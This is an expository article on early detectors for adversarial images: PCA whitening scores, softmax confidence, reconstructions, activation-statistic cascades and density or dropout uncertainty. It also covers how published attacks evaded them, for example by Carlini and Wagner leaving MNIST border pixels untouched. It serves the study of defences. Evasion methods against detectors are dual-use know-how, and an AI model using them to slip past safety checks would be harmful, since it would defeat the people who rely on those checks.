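# Early detectors for adversarial images and the effect of base rates on their alarms

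## Adversarial images and the measures used to score a detector

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and made such images for every network they studied. In 2016 and 2017, several research groups proposed detectors, programs that examine an image or the classifier's response to it and raise an alarm if the image looks adversarial. Many of these detectors scored very well in their inventors' tests. Judging those scores requires knowing what the detectors checked for, which attacks produced the test images, and what the scores measure.

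### What a classifier outputs

An image reaches a neural network as a list of numbers: one brightness value per pixel for a grey image, three per pixel for a colour one. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and these intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The last layer produces one number for each class that the network can name. These are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

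$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the softmax probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The class with the highest probability becomes the label, and researchers usually call that probability the classifier's confidence.

A network can be highly confident in a wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example, which starts with a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers shifted each pixel value by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

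Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect by the number of pixels. Suppose an activation is roughly a weighted sum of $n$ input values, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who moves every value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$ even if $\epsilon$ stays the same, and a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Random noise does far less damage because its contributions mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got about half of them right. With adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large, the classifiers they attacked got none right.

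A clean image is one that nobody has altered to fool a classifier. The perturbation is the difference between an adversarial image and the image it came from, and three norms are commonly used to measure its size. The $L_0$ norm counts the pixels that changed. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the two images' pixel values, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used all three in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and conceded that none perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

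Papers differ on whether an image must fool the classifier to count as adversarial. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls every image produced by an attack adversarial, even if the classifier still labels it correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses the term only for images that change the classifier's label. Under the broader definition, a detector can get credit for catching images that the classifier still labels correctly.

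### The test images and the attacks

Most of the early experiments used one of three public collections of labelled images. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes, such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet is much harder because its photographs fall into 1,000 classes and the networks that classify them take larger inputs. Inception v3, a network that many attack papers used, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Some researchers used Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

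In this literature, an attack is a program that makes adversarial images, usually with full access to the classifier's parameters. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. One attack is stronger than another if it succeeds more often or needs a smaller perturbation.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, shifts all the pixel values by the same small amount. Its designers wanted speed, and it often fails. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), the ImageNet classifier mislabelled about 63% to 69% of the images the method produced. The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues takes many smaller steps of the same kind, so its perturbations are finer and cause more errors. The gap is widest in targeted attacks. When Carlini and Wagner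 drew the target labels at random for Inception v3, the single-step method succeeded 2% of the time and the iterative one 99%.

L-BFGS, the original attack of Szegedy and colleagues, is named after an optimisation algorithm and searches for the smallest $L_2$ change that produces a chosen label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change that produces any wrong label. Its perturbations were about a fifth the size of those from fast gradient sign on small images and less than a tenth on ImageNet. They were also slightly smaller than those from L-BFGS. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels by a lot and leaves the rest alone. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), it succeeded on 97% of attempts with MNIST digits and altered 32 of the 784 pixels on average. JSMA needs so much computation that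 Carlini and Wagner could not run it on ImageNet.

The Carlini-Wagner attack comes in three versions, one for each norm. It seeks the smallest change that makes the classifier assign a chosen label, and it lets the attacker set how confident the classifier will be in that label. It never failed in its inventors' tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its $L_0$ and $L_2$ perturbations were two to ten times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks, while its $L_\infty$ perturbations were about the same size as the iterative method's.

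Fast gradient sign therefore ranks lowest and Carlini-Wagner highest. The attacks between them have no clear order, because JSMA minimises a different quantity from DeepFool or L-BFGS. Later work often uses projected gradient descent (PGD). *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes PGD as a relative of the basic iterative method that starts from a random point near the clean image.

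### From correct labels to alarms

Researchers first tried to build classifiers that label adversarial images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed adversarial images into the training data, a technique known as adversarial training. On MNIST, this cut the network's error rate on fast gradient sign images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But fast gradient sign was the weakest of the attacks, and the network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%.

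Another remedy, defensive distillation, at first seemed more effective. It trains a second network on the softmax probabilities of a first one, and its inventors reported that it lowered the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) slightly modified a standard attack and succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images. The defence had inflated the logits, which made the existing attacks fail but did not remove the adversarial images. Stronger attacks that the two researchers published soon afterwards succeeded every time.

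By October 2016, many defences against adversarial images had failed. In the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) showed a slide of a dozen "failed defenses", including dropout, added noise, ensembles of networks, and cleaning the image with an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input). Goodfellow's conclusions began "Attacking is easy" and "Defending is difficult". In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe how attackers got round a group of defences shortly after a leading conference had accepted them for 2018.

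In 2017, Carlini and Wagner wrote that this difficulty had led researchers to turn to detection, and they counted ten detection schemes in seven papers within about a year. A detector only has to determine whether somebody has tampered with an image, not recover its true label. The system around it can then refuse the image, pass it to a person, or fall back on something that does not depend on the classifier. For example, a bank's cheque reader could send a suspicious cheque to a clerk, and a self-driving car could slow down or rely on its other sensors.

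The difficulty of the detector's task depends on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector is present. An aware attacker knows about the detector and tries to fool both it and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner divide aware attackers into those with perfect knowledge, who have the detector's parameters, and those with limited knowledge, who know the detector's type and training method but do not have the trained detector itself. These categories describe only knowledge of the detector, and even an unaware attacker may have full knowledge of the classifier. Success against unaware attackers is a minimum requirement, which Carlini and Wagner think any detector should meet easily.

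### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each image a number, the detector score, which by convention is higher for more suspicious images. Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold, and an image whose score lies beyond it triggers an alarm. Suppose that a researcher tests a detector on 100 adversarial and 100 clean images and gets these invented counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
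| Adversarial images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean images | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial images that trigger an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Many papers call it recall or the detection rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that trigger an alarm, here 5%. Precision is the share of alarms triggered by adversarial images, here 90 out of 95, or 94.7%. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are adversarial, here 50% because the researcher chose equal numbers of adversarial and clean images.

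The counts depend on the threshold. With a stricter threshold, the same detector might catch 60 adversarial images and raise one false alarm, while with a looser one it might catch 97 and raise 20. Plain accuracy holds for only one threshold, so Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, instead reported two measures that cover all thresholds.

The first starts from the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic), which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from strict to loose. The example gives three points on the curve: a TPR of 60% at an FPR of 1%, 90% at 5%, and 97% at 20%. The AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a random adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Joining the three points and the two corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of about 96%, so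 the detector correctly ranks about 9,600 of the 10,000 possible pairs of one adversarial and one clean image. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale on which anything above 90% is "excellent", though they called the scale debatable.

The AUROC gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. In the example, about four fifths of the area comes from the part of the curve where the detector raises alarms on more than 20% of clean images. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently at an FPR of 1%, where a working system would more likely have to operate.

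The other measure, AUPR, is the area under the curve of precision against TPR. It also reaches 100% for a perfect detector, but a detector that gives random scores has an AUPR about equal to the base rate of the test set. An AUPR therefore means little unless the reader knows that rate. Random scores would give an AUPR of about 50% on the set above and about 10% on a set with 100 adversarial and 900 clean images.

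Precision depends on the mix in the same way, but the TPR and the FPR do not, because each is computed from only one kind of image. The AUROC is built from these two rates, so it does not depend on the mix either. This makes results from different test sets easier to compare, but the AUROC does not show that a larger share of alarms are false when attacks are rare. In their appendix, Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that the AUROC is "not ideal" when the two kinds of image have very different base rates, which they said can happen in practice.

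## Detecting adversarial images from pixels, output confidence and reconstructions

One of the first detectors grew out of an attempt to make adversarial perturbations visible. In *Visible Progress on Adversarial Images and a New Saliency Map*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) applied a standard statistical transformation called whitening to colour images, which made the adversarial images look clearly different from the clean ones. They later rewrote the paper around detection, and a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference accepted it in 2017 as *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. The new version has three detectors. The main one computes a single statistic from the whitened pixels, the second uses the classifier's softmax probabilities, and the third uses an attempt to rebuild the image from the classifier's output.

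### Principal components and whitening

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes a collection of images by the patterns in which their pixels vary together. It treats each image as a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 784 for MNIST, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 12,288 for Tiny-ImageNet.

The calculation starts by averaging the $n$ training images to get $\mu$ and subtracting this average from each of them. This centres the data, so every number now shows how far a pixel value lies above or below its average. The next step is the covariance matrix, a table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns that records how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together:

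$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

A standard decomposition splits this matrix into $C = U\Lambda U^\top$. Each column of $U$ is a principal component, a pattern the size of an image and at right angles to all the other patterns. The diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds the variance of the training images along each component, from largest to smallest. Multiplying a centred image by $U^\top$ gives its coefficients, which measure how much of each pattern the image contains. Whitening then divides each coefficient by that component's standard deviation in the training data:

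$$w = \Lambda^{-1/2}\,U^\top(x-\mu)$$

Across the training images, every whitened coefficient has a variance of 1 and no two of them are correlated.

In photographs, the first principal components are broad areas of light and dark, and the last are fine patterns that change from one pixel to the next. Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient detection of adversarial images*, ran PCA on CIFAR-10 and found most of the variance along the first few of the 3,072 components. An ordinary photograph contains very little of the last components, but whitening magnifies them to the same scale as the others.

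A toy example with two pixels shows what this does to a perturbation. Suppose the two pixels almost always have similar brightness in the training images, and that their covariance matrix, in the brightness steps of an 8-bit file, is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 200.5 & 199.5 \\ 199.5 & 200.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first component brightens both pixels together and has a variance of 400, so its standard deviation is 20. The second brightens one pixel and darkens the other, and its variance and standard deviation are both 1. If both pixels in an image are 14 steps brighter than average, the image's coefficients are $28/\sqrt{2} \approx 19.8$ and 0, which become 0.99 and 0 after whitening.

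If an attacker brightens both pixels by 3 steps, the first whitened coefficient rises from 0.99 to 1.20, which is still an ordinary value. If the attacker brightens one pixel by 3 steps and darkens the other by 3, the second whitened coefficient rises from 0 to 4.24, more than four standard deviations from the average, where training images are very rare. The two perturbations have the same $L_2$ size, but after whitening the second is 20 times as large.

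The formula divides by zero if a component has no variance, so programmers often add a small constant before dividing, as the lecture notes *Data Preprocessing* do. Components with almost no variance turned out to be important on MNIST.

### A score from the last coefficients

Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that the late whitened coefficients of adversarial images are more spread out than those of clean images. Their detector uses only this fact. It whitens an image, drops every coefficient before position $k$, and computes the variance of the rest:

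$$s(x) = \frac{1}{d-k+1}\sum_{j=k}^{d}(w_j-\bar{w})^2$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average of the remaining coefficients. The sum runs over the coefficients of a single image, so the detector can score each image separately. Suppose the last four whitened coefficients of a clean image are 0.6, −1.2, 1.0 and −0.4. Their variance is 0.74. A perturbation that adds 3, −2, −3 and 2 to them raises the variance to 7.44, and any threshold between these values separates the two images.

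Yadav and colleagues offer an intuition for why perturbations end up in these components: a person would notice a change to the leading ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the detector on fast gradient sign images and on images from an iterative attack, with these results:

| Dataset | Components used | AUROC, fast gradient sign | AUROC, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 700th to 784th | 100% | 100% |
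| CIFAR-10 | 2,500th to 3,072nd | 100% | 92.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000th to 12,288th | 100% | 92.4% |

All six scores are excellent on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. But if a detector's scores for clean and adversarial images followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 92.8% would catch only about 40% of adversarial images at an FPR of 1%. The real scores may not follow such curves, so the 40% is only an illustration.

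These attacks came from an attacker unaware of the detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to produce adversarial images with typical statistics, as an aware attacker would, and concluded that such an attacker must either make a less deceptive image or fail. Carlini and Wagner later got past the PCA detector by changing only the leading components.

### The empty borders of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner began their examination of the PCA detector by reproducing its result on MNIST. They measured how much the training images use each of the 784 components by averaging the absolute value of its coefficient:

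$$S(j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\mathrm{PCA}(X_i)_j\right|$$

They then used their own attack to find the nearest adversarial image for every test digit, and computed the same averages for those images. The two sets agreed on the first components and differed substantially on the later ones, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported. On this dataset, the detector caught an attacker who didn't know about it.

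Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels. Each MNIST digit sits in the middle of its 28-by-28 grid, so most pixels along the edge are zero in nearly every clean image. PCA orders components by variance, so the last 74 are concentrated on these nearly constant pixels and together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images. Typical attacks change the whole image and leave slightly positive values along the border. Those values show up in the last 74 components, which are almost zero for clean digits.

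Hendrycks and Gimpel's score for MNIST uses the 700th to the 784th components. Carlini and Wagner traced the last 74 of these 85 components, or 87%, to the image border. Whitening also divides by the standard deviation, so even a faint grey in a corner produces an enormous coefficient unless the programmer has added a constant. The black borders of the clean digits, which the attacked digits lacked, are therefore enough to explain the perfect MNIST scores.

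An attacker can avoid this signal by leaving the border unchanged. In slides for a talk on the work, Carlini and Wagner described the attack as changing only regions that normal images also use. They concluded that researchers should separate "the artifacts of one attack" from intrinsic properties of adversarial images, and that tests on MNIST are not enough.

### Two different answers on CIFAR-10

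CIFAR-10's photographs have no black frame, so they are a better test of whether the late components carry a general signal. Carlini and Wagner repeated their measurement on them, found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images, and concluded that the detector works only on MNIST. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUROC of 92.8% on the same dataset, but the two tests used different attacks and measures, so the results may not conflict.

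The perturbations from Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative attack had an average $L_2$ size of 0.43 on CIFAR-10. Carlini-Wagner perturbations are smaller, averaging 0.169 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network in another experiment in Carlini and Wagner's paper. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and the change spread evenly over all 3,072 values, 0.43 is about two brightness steps per value, and 0.169 is less than one.

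Perturbation size strongly affects a detector that measures variance. Whitening is linear, so if two perturbations have the same pattern but one is 2.5 times smaller, it adds 2.5 times less to each late coefficient. Variance grows with the square of these additions, so the smaller perturbation raises the score only about a sixth as much. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, that would lower the AUROC from 92.8% to about 59%, not far above random guessing. The real patterns probably differed too, which could raise or lower the AUROC.

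The different measures may also have contributed. Carlini and Wagner averaged each component over many images and compared these averages one by one. Hendrycks and Gimpel pooled 573 coefficients from a single image into one number. A slight increase spread over hundreds of components is easy to miss when each is compared separately, but it can add up in a pooled score. Neither paper gives an AUROC for the variance score on Carlini-Wagner images from CIFAR-10, which would settle how much each difference mattered.

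The two results are compatible if the late components reveal large perturbations but not the smallest ones that fool the classifier. In that case, the 92.8% applies only to one attack at one perturbation size. The perfect scores for fast gradient sign are consistent with this, since its perturbations are the coarsest.

### Principal components of a single image

Researchers continued to look for signs of attack in principal components. PCA on the whole ImageNet dataset takes too much computation, so Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2019), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, ran it on each image separately, treating the image's rows as the data points. An image of 224 by 224 pixels then has 224 components.

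Their program removes the image's components one at a time, beginning with the least important, and classifies the image rebuilt from the rest after each removal. It stops when the label changes and records the number of components left, $k$, and the softmax probability, $p$. A label that depends on faint detail should change sooner than one that depends on the main shapes, so clean and adversarial images should have different values of $k$ and $p$.

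Jere and colleagues tested this with three ImageNet networks and three attacks (DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner). For each of the nine network-attack pairs, they made 100 adversarial images and trained a simple classifier to tell their $(k, p)$ values from those of 128 clean images. The classifier was right 94.81% of the time on images from the same pair. On images from other networks and attacks, the average detection rate was 93.36%, which suggested that different attacks leave a similar trace, although none of the attackers knew about the detector.

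In *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022) repeated the experiment with more attacks and called the original results "highly optimistic". They noted that the 2019 paper did not give the settings of its attacks. Their simplest detector, a logistic regression on $k$ and $p$, had these accuracies on test images for the network ResNet-18, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the attack:

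| Attack | Setting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | – | 99.0% |
| DeepFool | $\epsilon$ = 0.01 | 83.5% |
| DeepFool | $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | 84.5% |
| PGD | $\epsilon$ = 0.01 | 79.5% |
| PGD | $\epsilon$ = 0.05 | 58.5% |
| Fast gradient sign | $\epsilon$ = 0.03 | 69.5% |
| Fast gradient sign | $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | 64.0% |
| Fast gradient sign | $\epsilon$ = 0.5 | 81.0% |

This is almost the reverse of the result with the whitened coefficients. The detector was nearly perfect against Carlini-Wagner, the strongest attack, and did much worse against fast gradient sign, the weakest. This is probably because the Carlini-Wagner attack raises the wrong class's logit only until it is just above the correct one's. The correct label still had the second-highest logit in 96.4% of Carlini-Wagner images, compared with at most 6.4% of fast gradient sign images. Removing a few components was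 therefore enough to change the label, and for ResNet-18 the new label was always correct.

The $(k, p)$ method seems to respond largely to how narrowly the wrong label outscores the others. An attacker can widen that margin by raising the confidence setting in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Gupte and colleagues themselves suspected that an attacker who knew about the method could evade it.

### Output confidence

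A narrow win for the wrong label also shows up directly in the softmax probabilities, and these are all that Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax detector uses. A classifier is usually confident about clean images, so its probabilities are far from uniform. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes tends to leave them closer to uniform. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, puts a number on this. With $K$ classes, the divergence of the probabilities $p_i$ from the uniform distribution is

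$$D = \log K + \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

$D$ is 0 if all classes are equally likely and $\log K$ if one class has all the probability. If a classifier with ten classes gives one class 99% and divides the remaining 1% evenly among the others, $D$ is 2.22 with natural logarithms. If an attack leaves the wrong class at 51% and the right one at 49%, $D$ falls to 1.61. For this detector, low values are suspicious, so it raises an alarm when $D$ is below its threshold.

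The method depends heavily on when the attack stops. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 version, the image generator stopped once the classifier's confidence in the wrong label passed 50%. An attacker can instead continue until the probabilities look typical. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this and found that it required a larger perturbation, so the detector makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

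Wiyatno and colleagues think the softmax detector suits only attacks such as JSMA that stop as soon as the image is misclassified. They doubt it would work against the Carlini-Wagner attack when the attacker sets the confidence. They also point out that ImageNet classifiers are often less confident about clean images, because they spread probability over many more classes. The panda example from 2014 shows both problems. GoogLeNet was far less confident about the clean photograph than about the adversarial one, so this detector would have rated the clean photograph as more suspicious.

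### Reconstructions

The remaining detector adds a decoder, a network that reconstructs the image from the classifier's logits alone. MNIST has ten classes, so the decoder's input is only ten numbers. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained the classifier and decoder together on clean images only. The logits of a clean digit contain enough information for a reasonably good reconstruction. An adversarial digit produces logits unlike those used to train the decoder, and Wiyatno and colleagues describe the resulting reconstructions as noisier.

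Another small network receives the reconstruction, the logits and the classifier's confidence, and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. Unlike the decoder, this network needs adversarial images for training. On MNIST, the complete system had an AUROC of 96.2%.

The idea has an advantage over the softmax detector, because an attacker who only raises the classifier's confidence may still produce strange logits. But every part of the system is differentiable, so an attacker with access to it can calculate how each pixel affects both the label and the alarm. Wiyatno and colleagues therefore expected that an attacker who knew about the detector could fool both it and the classifier. They also wanted tests on other datasets and attacks. Carlini and Wagner retested only the PCA detector, so their border-pixel finding does not directly explain the 96.2%. However, that score also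 comes from MNIST, where the PCA detector's perfect result had an accidental cause.

### Disturbing the image and checking the label

Hendrycks and Gimpel also described a preliminary experiment that needs no statistics of typical images. They squared the pixel values of an adversarial CIFAR-10 image, blurred the result slightly and took the square root. The processed image often no longer fooled the network, so a change in the predicted label could serve as the alarm. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which partly cancels out a perturbation that varies from one pixel to the next.

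An attacker who expects this processing can coordinate the changes across neighbouring pixels, but must make them larger. Hendrycks and Gimpel put the average increase in $L_2$ size at 35%. The 2016 version of their paper reports a similar test on a network trained on images in a colour format that separates brightness from colour. The average perturbation grew from 1.75 to 2.44, about 40%. Perturbations in that format were already visible to a person before the extra processing.

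Yadav and colleagues combined this approach with principal components in a detector called PERT. PERT computes the principal components of the training images in advance. For each new image, it adds random noise to some of the last coefficients, turns the result back into an image and runs the classifier on it. It repeats this up to a fixed number of times and raises an alarm if any label differs from the original.

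PERT therefore uses the late components without requiring an adversarial image to have unusual values there. It relies on the image being close to the boundary between two labels, where a small disturbance can push it across. Yadav and colleagues acknowledged that a random disturbance may go in the wrong direction and miss the boundary. More attempts make a crossing more likely but take more computation, so they also built a version that stops as soon as there is enough evidence to decide whether the image is adversarial.

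## Detecting them from the network's activations and from unstable predictions

Detectors can also look for signs of attack in a classifier's activations. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) applied principal component analysis to activations, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel had applied it to pixels. Other researchers measured how far an image's activations lie from those of the training images, or how much a small disturbance changes the classifier's output.

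### A 99% detector that its inventors dropped

Li and Li used L-BFGS to make 4,000 adversarial images for VGG, a deep ImageNet classifier. They then ran PCA on the network's fourteenth-layer activations for these images and 50,000 clean photographs. The adversarial images were mixed in with the clean ones along the first two components, but along the last 1,000 to 1,500, some lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average, where clean images almost never fall. A detector that used these late components was more than 99% accurate.

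The two researchers nevertheless dropped this detector. The late components contribute almost nothing to the label, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces from them and still fool the classifier. Carlini and Wagner later used the same weakness against the detector based on whitened pixels.

The experiment also showed how a network can be confident in a label with a low logit. Clean images had an average of about one class with a logit above 20, while adversarial images had an average of 0.01. The adversarial images still got higher softmax probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, logits of 10 and 4 give the same probabilities as logits of 22 and 16. The attack had lowered the other classes' logits more than the winning class's.

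### Filter statistics and a cascade

Along the first 500 to 700 components, the adversarial images were less spread out than the clean ones. These components affect the label, so an attacker cannot simply erase the difference. Spread can only be measured over a collection, but a detector has to judge one image at a time, so Li and Li treated each image as a collection of pixels.

VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, are convolutional networks. Their early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. A filter computes one activation at each position, so its output is also a picture. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, so it turns a photograph into 64 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each picture holds 50,176 values, enough to calculate meaningful statistics from a single photograph.

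Five of the statistics are simple: the smallest value in a filter's output, the largest, and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The remaining statistic comes from PCA. At each position $p$, the layer's $K$ filters together give a list of $K$ activations, $a_p$. PCA on such lists from clean training images yields $K$ components $u_j$ with standard deviations $\sigma_j$. For a new image, the program whitens the list at each of the $n$ positions and averages the absolute values:

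$$s_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\frac{\left|u_j^\top(a_p-\bar{a})\right|}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average list in the training data. This gives one number per component, and there are as many components as filters. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters with six numbers for each, so it produces 384 numbers per image.

A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that here separates two groups with a flat boundary, decides whether these numbers look clean. Li and Li arranged several SVMs in a cascade, a design that engineers already used to find faces in photographs:

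1. The first SVM receives the statistics of the first convolutional layer. If it places the image far enough on the clean side, the cascade accepts the image and stops.
2. Otherwise the program adds the statistics of the next layer to the list, and another SVM judges the longer list.
3. This continues through the remaining layers. An image that no SVM has accepted triggers an alarm.

The cascade saves work because most clean images are easy to recognise. In early tests on VGG, the first layer alone accepted more than 80% of the clean images and none of the adversarial ones.

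Training also proceeded stage by stage. The researchers trained each SVM on equal numbers of adversarial and clean images, drawing the clean ones from a large pool. They then removed from the pool the clean images that the SVM accepted, so later SVMs learned from harder cases. They set the thresholds so that each stage passed on 97% of the adversarial images with AlexNet and 98% with VGG-16. An adversarial image that any stage accepts goes undetected, so five stages at 97% would together detect only about 86%.

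On 5,000 clean and 2,000 adversarial test images, the cascade had an average accuracy of 83.4% with AlexNet and 90.7% with VGG-16. Its AUROC with AlexNet was 90.7%. Single layers were less accurate, at 57.5% to 79.0% on AlexNet and 71.2% to 84.1% on VGG-16. If these accuracies cover the whole test set, a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 71.4%, because 5,000 of the 7,000 images were clean.

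Li and Li then tested the AlexNet cascade on 5,000 images that an evolutionary algorithm had produced. People cannot recognise anything in these images, but the network labels them with high confidence. The cascade had trained only on L-BFGS images, yet its accuracy was 97.3% and its AUROC 98.2%. This is weak evidence of transfer to other adversarial images, because the evolved images are not slightly altered photographs. Their filter statistics differed greatly from those of photographs even in the first layer. In a separate test on ResNet-50 with DeepFool images, the AUROC stayed above 90%, but for that test the SVMs had trained on DeepFool images.

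Carlini and Wagner's later retest did not support the inventors' expectation that the cascade would withstand attackers who knew about it. The inventors had reasoned that its statistics do not give an attacker usable gradients, which show how each pixel affects the result.

### Distance from the training images

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) starts from a geometric picture of the data. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise. Machine-learning researchers commonly assume that the meaningful ones lie on surfaces, called manifolds, with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels, as *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) explains. Moving along the manifold of handwritten sevens shifts or rotates the digit, while moving to another manifold can turn it into a different digit.

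An adversarial perturbation changes the label but not what the image shows. Feinman and colleagues therefore assumed that it pushes the image off the manifold, and they distinguished three situations:

- The image lies far from the training images of the wrong class. A measure of distance should reveal it.
- The image lies close to the wrong class and close to the boundary between the two labels. Distance may not reveal it, but the classifier's output there should be unstable.
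- The image lies close to the wrong class and far from the boundary, for example in a pocket that the wrong class's manifold partly surrounds. Such images are very hard to detect.

Their detector combines one score for distance with one for instability. The distance score uses the activations $\phi(x)$ in the last hidden layer, the one just before the logits, where the classes should have simpler shapes than in pixel space. If the classifier gives image $x$ the label $t$, the detector compares it with the set $X_t$ of training images that have this label:

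$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is a kernel density estimate. Each training image adds nearly 1 to the total if its activations are close to those of $x$ and nearly 0 if they are far away. A low total is a sign that $x$ may be adversarial.

Suppose the last hidden layer has only two activations, $\sigma$ is 1, and the training images labelled "cat" lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A clean cat at (0.5, 0.5) has a squared distance of 0.5 from each of them, so its density is $3e^{-0.5} \approx 1.82$. An adversarial image at (2, 2) that also gets the label "cat" has squared distances of 8, 5 and 5, so its density is $e^{-8}+2e^{-5} \approx 0.014$. The detector takes the negative logarithm so that higher scores are more suspicious, which gives −0.6 for the clean image and 4.3 for the adversarial one.

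The result depends on the bandwidth $\sigma$. With $\sigma$ = 4, the two densities would be 2.91 and 2.07, and the images would be hard to tell apart. With a very small $\sigma$, even a clean image would have a density near zero unless it almost coincided with a training image.

Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through the steps of the basic iterative method. The density for the correct class fell while the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the label changed. This fits the idea that an attack moves an image towards the wrong class, but also shows that an attack can raise the density that the detector checks.

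### Fifty runs with random gaps

The instability score relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of activations each time an image passes through the network. Programmers normally stop using dropout once training is over. Feinman and colleagues left it on and ran each image through the network 50 times, which produced 50 slightly different lists of softmax probabilities. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the list from run $i$ and $T$ is the number of runs, the uncertainty is

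$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i^\top\hat{y}_i - \bar{y}^\top\bar{y}, \qquad \bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i$$

The score equals the variance of each class's probability over the runs, summed over the classes. The researchers used the average over the classes instead of the sum, which divides every score by the same number and doesn't change their ranking.

In a small example with two classes and four runs, a clean image gets probabilities of 97%, 99%, 98% and 98% for "cat", and "dog" gets the rest. The variance for each class is 0.00005, so $U$ is 0.0001. An adversarial image near the boundary gets 90%, 20%, 70% and 40% for "cat". These probabilities average 55%, the variance for each class is 0.0725, and $U$ is 0.145, more than a thousand times as high.

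In theory, this method's use of dropout approximates a Bayesian model, in which many functions fit the training data and their outputs are compared. The outputs should be similar where there is plenty of training data and differ elsewhere. The method requires running at least part of the network 50 times for each image.

### Where one score fails and the other works

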